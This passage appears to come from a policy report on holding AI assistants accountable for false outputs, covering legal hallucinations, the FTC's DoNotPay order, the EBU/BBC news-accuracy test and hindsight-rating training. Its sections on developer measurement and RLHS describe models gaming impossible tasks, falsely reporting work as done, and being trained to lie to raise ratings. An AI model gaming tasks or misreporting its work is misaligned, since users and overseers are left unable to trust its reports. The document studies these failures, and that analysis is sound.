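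Most legal work also has no opponent to check it. If an assistant writes a will or a lease with a faulty clause, nobody may read it critically until a dispute arises years later. An invented case is easy to expose, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the argument.

Courts also make the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi whose order cited a nonexistent decision, included invented passages of a law and relied on declarations from fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool. In October 2026, an appeals court removed the judge from the case. The right to appeal gave the parties a second check, but the order had already taken effect.

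### The robot lawyer that nobody had tested

A regulator can find out what neither users nor their opponents can see, such as whether a company ever tested its product. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, found this out about DoNotPay, a company that sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer" for $36 every two months.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, DoNotPay's website offered "ironclad" letters demanding payment for a broken contract, and its advertisements said that customers could sue anyone at the press of a button. The company also claimed that another feature could check a small company's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. The site displayed praise attributed to the *Los Angeles Times* that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a platform for young writers.

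The FTC alleged that the product did much less. A victim of assault who chose "Sue Now" had to describe the incident in a short phrase. The chatbot gave the same irrelevant reply to any questions or concerns she added at the end. The service then produced a half-page letter containing her phrase, a sum of money and a warning about the cost of losing in court. According to the complaint, employees had not tested the quality of the documents and advice from most of the legal features, and the company had hired no lawyers to do so. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying these allegations.

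Such a letter is close to a credence good, because a customer without legal training cannot tell what it should have contained. Some subscribers did complain that the service had not asked for relevant facts or had produced documents they could not use, but the advertising continued. In January 2022, the company's chief executive promised the State Bar of California, which was investigating the service, to stop calling it the world's first robot lawyer. The FTC still found the phrase in app stores in November 2023.

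The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 imposes several duties:

- DoNotPay may not claim that its service works like a human lawyer, or performs any other professional service like a professional, without reliable evidence gathered by qualified people.
- It must pay $193,000.
- It must tell everyone who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement.
- It must keep records of complaints and refund requests, and of any test results that cast doubt on its claims.

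The order normally lasts 20 years. It forbids the conduct whether or not customers leave, so it does what the fourth premise requires and what users' complaints had not achieved. The duty to keep unfavourable test results also makes it harder to hide a fault from a later investigation.

However, the order came more than three years after the California investigation began, and $193,000 is what about 900 subscribers would pay in a year. The order also concerns the company's claims about its product, not the assistant's claims about a particular job. A company could have evidence for everything in its advertising, and its assistant could still tell a customer that it had checked a contract when it had not.

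One organisation commenting on the draft order wanted DoNotPay to audit its system before releasing it and throughout its use. The FTC (2025) declined to require this, arguing that the company would need evidence before making claims anyway. The order therefore does not require a company that makes no claims about performance to test anything.

### Who is liable for an assistant's mistakes?

The law could hold companies liable for an assistant's individual false statements as well as for their advertising. In Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory markets, a duty to solve the buyer's problem helped far more than reputation did. A similar legal duty could make a company pay for an assistant's false statement even if the customer never considers leaving, but she would still have to discover the mistake before she could sue.

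*Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people* (2026), a set of notes for a talk, summarises the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot told a grieving customer about a policy that did not exist. A tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had said and awarded the customer damages.

Liability here fell on the company that used the chatbot to serve its customers, which need not be the company that developed the model. But an airline that has to pay for invented policies has reason to test the chatbot and demand improvements from its supplier, and it is a much larger customer than any passenger. The shop owner has no such company between her and the developer. If her assistant's false report loses her a few dollars in wrong discounts, suing would cost far more than she could recover.

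Professionals cannot pass responsibility for a false citation on to software, and in 2026 courts made liability stricter for lawyers. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. In April, an appeals court dealing with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a legal research tool, warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal suppliers.

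US federal policy on developers was moving in the opposite direction at the start of the year. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, saying that the complaint did not meet the law's requirements and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* refers to a White House plan that required the agency to review all its final orders. Alston & Bird, a law firm, reports an executive order of 11 December 2025 on federal pre-emption of state AI laws. If that policy succeeds, it could remove duties that states have placed on developers.

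DoNotPay's order looks less likely to be withdrawn than Rytr's was. In explaining why the FTC withdrew the Rytr order, an official objected to condemning a service merely because people could misuse it, and said that the agency was targeting fraud. DoNotPay was accused of making false claims to its own customers. Still, the Rytr reversal shows that a regulator can withdraw a penalty for political reasons, which makes such penalties a less reliable threat over the 20 years that these orders are supposed to last.

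### Journalists who marked answers about the news

Outsiders can test an assistant before anyone suffers a loss. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest such test of answers about the news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Professional journalists marked more than 3,000 answers to questions about news and current affairs.

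The EBU and BBC report found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problems concerned sources, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that had never made it. These affected 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 17%. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says that 81% of answers had some problem when minor faults are included.

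Readers could have found many of these errors by opening the cited article, but they usually ask an assistant to avoid reading it. The journalists checked the articles for them and marked sourcing errors separately from other faults. A published test can therefore help with the first premise. It can also help with the third, because the developer can learn from it what is wrong, which a thumbs-down does not show.

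The results may have encouraged improvement. In an earlier BBC test, published in February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems, compared with 37% in the BBC's part of the later study. Nobody can say how much of this fall was due to bad publicity, because developers also released better models between the two tests. In announcing the results, the EBU (2025) called for continued independent monitoring and said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. Until someone repeats it, the error rates describe assistants from 2025, not the much stronger models of late 2026.

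Developers would have more reason to act on such tests if users chose assistants by the results, but there is little sign that they do. Gemini did worst on sources in October 2025, yet it gained ground among American users in 2026, according to the YouGov surveys described earlier. Google may have fixed the fault by then, and most people use an assistant for many things besides news. Still, the bad result evidently did not stop Gemini from gaining ground. Similarly, the laboratory buyers studied by Huck and colleagues often ignored sellers' records.

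A test can influence a developer even if no user reads the results. An embarrassing headline may worry the company's managers, and a business may use the results to choose a supplier. But the developer can train the assistant to do well on the kinds of question in the test without fixing similar faults elsewhere. For example, a test of answers about news would not detect an assistant that falsely reports a bug as fixed.

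The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because assistants compete with them for readers and damage their reputation by misquoting them. This gives them a reason to look for errors that a neutral tester might miss, but it may also make them strict about what counts as a significant error.

### What developers can measure themselves

The developer of a coding assistant can often detect a false report more easily than any outsider because it can compare the report with the record of what the assistant did. Yang and colleagues made this comparison on a small scale. A developer could do it for millions of reports, subject to its privacy rules, without waiting for complaints. This would fix the problems with both the first and third premises, since the result concerns only overclaiming.

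System cards already contain related figures, such as the 37.5% rate of gaming on impossible problems that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview. But a gaming rate does not measure false reports, because a model may openly admit to gaming. If a model games 375 of 1,000 impossible problems and tells the user in 200 of those cases, it has made 175 false reports. Another model with the same gaming rate might have made 375 or none.

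A figure for false reports also needs the right denominator. For example, a model might fail 50 of 1,000 ordinary tasks and report success on 20 of those failures, while its successor fails only 20 tasks and reports success on 10. False reports have fallen from 2% to 1% of all tasks, which benefits users. But the share of failures reported as successes has risen from 40% to 50%, so users have more reason to doubt the model's reports of success on hard tasks. A developer that publishes only the first figure can truthfully say that it has halved false reports, but its readers won't see this increase.

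Developers report all such figures themselves. They choose the tasks, the grading software and which results to publish, and customers usually cannot repeat the tests. Publishing the details lets readers check a company's averages, as with Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.

Measurement also has to affect decisions. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised that deception could block a release. Outsiders can see which models a company releases, but not how many it held back or how bad a result would have to be to block a release.

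### Ratings given after the outcome is known

Developers could also keep using ratings but ask for them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) with assistants that help people choose a product, a restaurant or a course.

In the shopping version, the assistant can see the prices and features of three products. The customer cannot see the features and has to ask. One round of training data comes about as follows:

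1. A customer, played by a language model, asks about a feature she needs, such as a television with 8K resolution.
2. The assistant answers, and she buys one of the three products or none.
3. A model of the world simulates what happens next, for instance that she unpacks the television and finds that it lacks 8K.
4. An evaluator, also a language model, compares this experience with one from another service and says which it prefers.
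5. The researchers train the assistant to produce answers like those the evaluator preferred.

Ordinary training on immediate feedback leaves out the third step, so the evaluator has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The assistant can influence that guess by what it says.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and none of the three on offer has 8K. As in the study, a suitable television at the lowest available price is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the assistant falsely says that one has 8K and leaves her 90% sure of it, she expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 when she rates the conversation. If it tells the truth, she buys nothing and expects 0, so immediate feedback rewards the lie. If she instead gives her rating after opening the box, the lie has a value of −1 and the truth still has a value of 0.

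The simulated outcome can penalise a lie even when it is somewhat inaccurate. If the model of the world wrongly gives the television a 30% chance of having 8K, the lie scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is still worse than the truth. If the model put the chance above 50%, it would reward the lie. But the simulation does not depend on the assistant's sales talk, so the assistant cannot raise its score by being more persuasive.

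In the simulations, training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction while the real benefit to customers fell below zero. With simulated outcomes, both rose. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained assistants. The participants rated the conversation, and those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. They rated the service again and could return the product:

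| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

Users rated the two assistants almost equally right after the conversation, although one was leading many of them to buy the wrong product. This is strong evidence that when users give a rating can matter more than whether they are willing to give one. Training with simulated outcomes also slightly improved the assistant's results on general tests of hallucination and sycophancy, which it had not been specifically trained for.

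The experiment was very different from ordinary use. Language models supplied all the preferences for training, the assistants were small models from 2023 and 2024, and the participants received answers written in advance about products they did not really need. Simulating whether a career change will work out would be much harder than checking whether a television has 8K. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect would need a more elaborate simulation.

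*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) takes a more direct approach, using a browser-based system called BITE to ask real users for feedback again after they have acted on an assistant's answers. In a two-week trial, users' later judgements differed from their first ones most on trust and relevance. The results are exploratory, but they suggest that people change their minds once they have used an answer.

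Even feedback given in hindsight misses many of the harms described earlier. In the shopping study, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so a customer talked out of a suitable television would never learn what she had missed, like the simulated travellers in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Buyers learned whether the product met their requirement but not whether a cheaper one would have too, so they could overpay without knowing it.

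A later rating would not have corrected the error in METR's first trial, because the software developers still misjudged AI's effect after the study. A later rating also misses harm to users' colleagues, who do not get to rate the assistant.

### Will buyers pay for checks themselves?

Defenders of markets can reply that none of this requires a regulator. If buyers cannot judge a service, someone can sell them an assessment, as surveyors do for house buyers. A large company can afford to hire a tester, and one auditor can protect thousands of customers.

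This has happened in law. Charlotin sells a program, Pelaikan, that checks the references in a document before a lawyer files it. Users can check three documents a month for free and need a paid plan for more. Charlotin's database and Vaquill's analysis of it are both free, and both can attract customers to the products that Charlotin and Vaquill sell. Sales of those products can then fund public information that nobody would buy on its own.

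But lawyers want such checks largely because courts punish them for invented citations. Many lawyers would never discover a false case through their own experience. The market for checking therefore grew under a duty that courts enforce, and is not clear evidence that buyers would have created it without that duty.

Paying for a specialised product has also not removed the fault. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and others, which found that legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they look up real documents before answering. These rates may be out of date, but courts were still finding errors from such tools in 2026. Three rounds of AI review also missed 14 invented cases in the New York lawyer's brief. A buyer can easily test whether a program recognises a fake citation, but would find it much harder to tell whether a program reviews legal arguments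 well, so the check can itself be a credence good.

Lawyers in small practices may also be the least able to pay someone else to check their work. According to *Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people*, solo lawyers and small firms account for 90% of the filings that courts sanctioned. Large firms have research databases and staff who review each other's work.

Markets have done less for people who use assistants at home. Suppose a thorough test of an assistant's medical advice costs $200,000 and would be worth $1 to each of a million users. The test would be worth five times its cost, but no single user will pay for it, and anyone can read the results for free once they are published. Subscriptions to a testing service could spread the cost, as consumer magazines do for washing machines, but reviews of assistants can go out of date faster because a developer can change an assistant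 the week after it is tested.

Public broadcasters ran the news test and had their own reason to, since the false attributions damaged them. When an assistant underrates a patient's emergency, no similar organisation has its name on the wrong answer, so none has the same reason to run a test.
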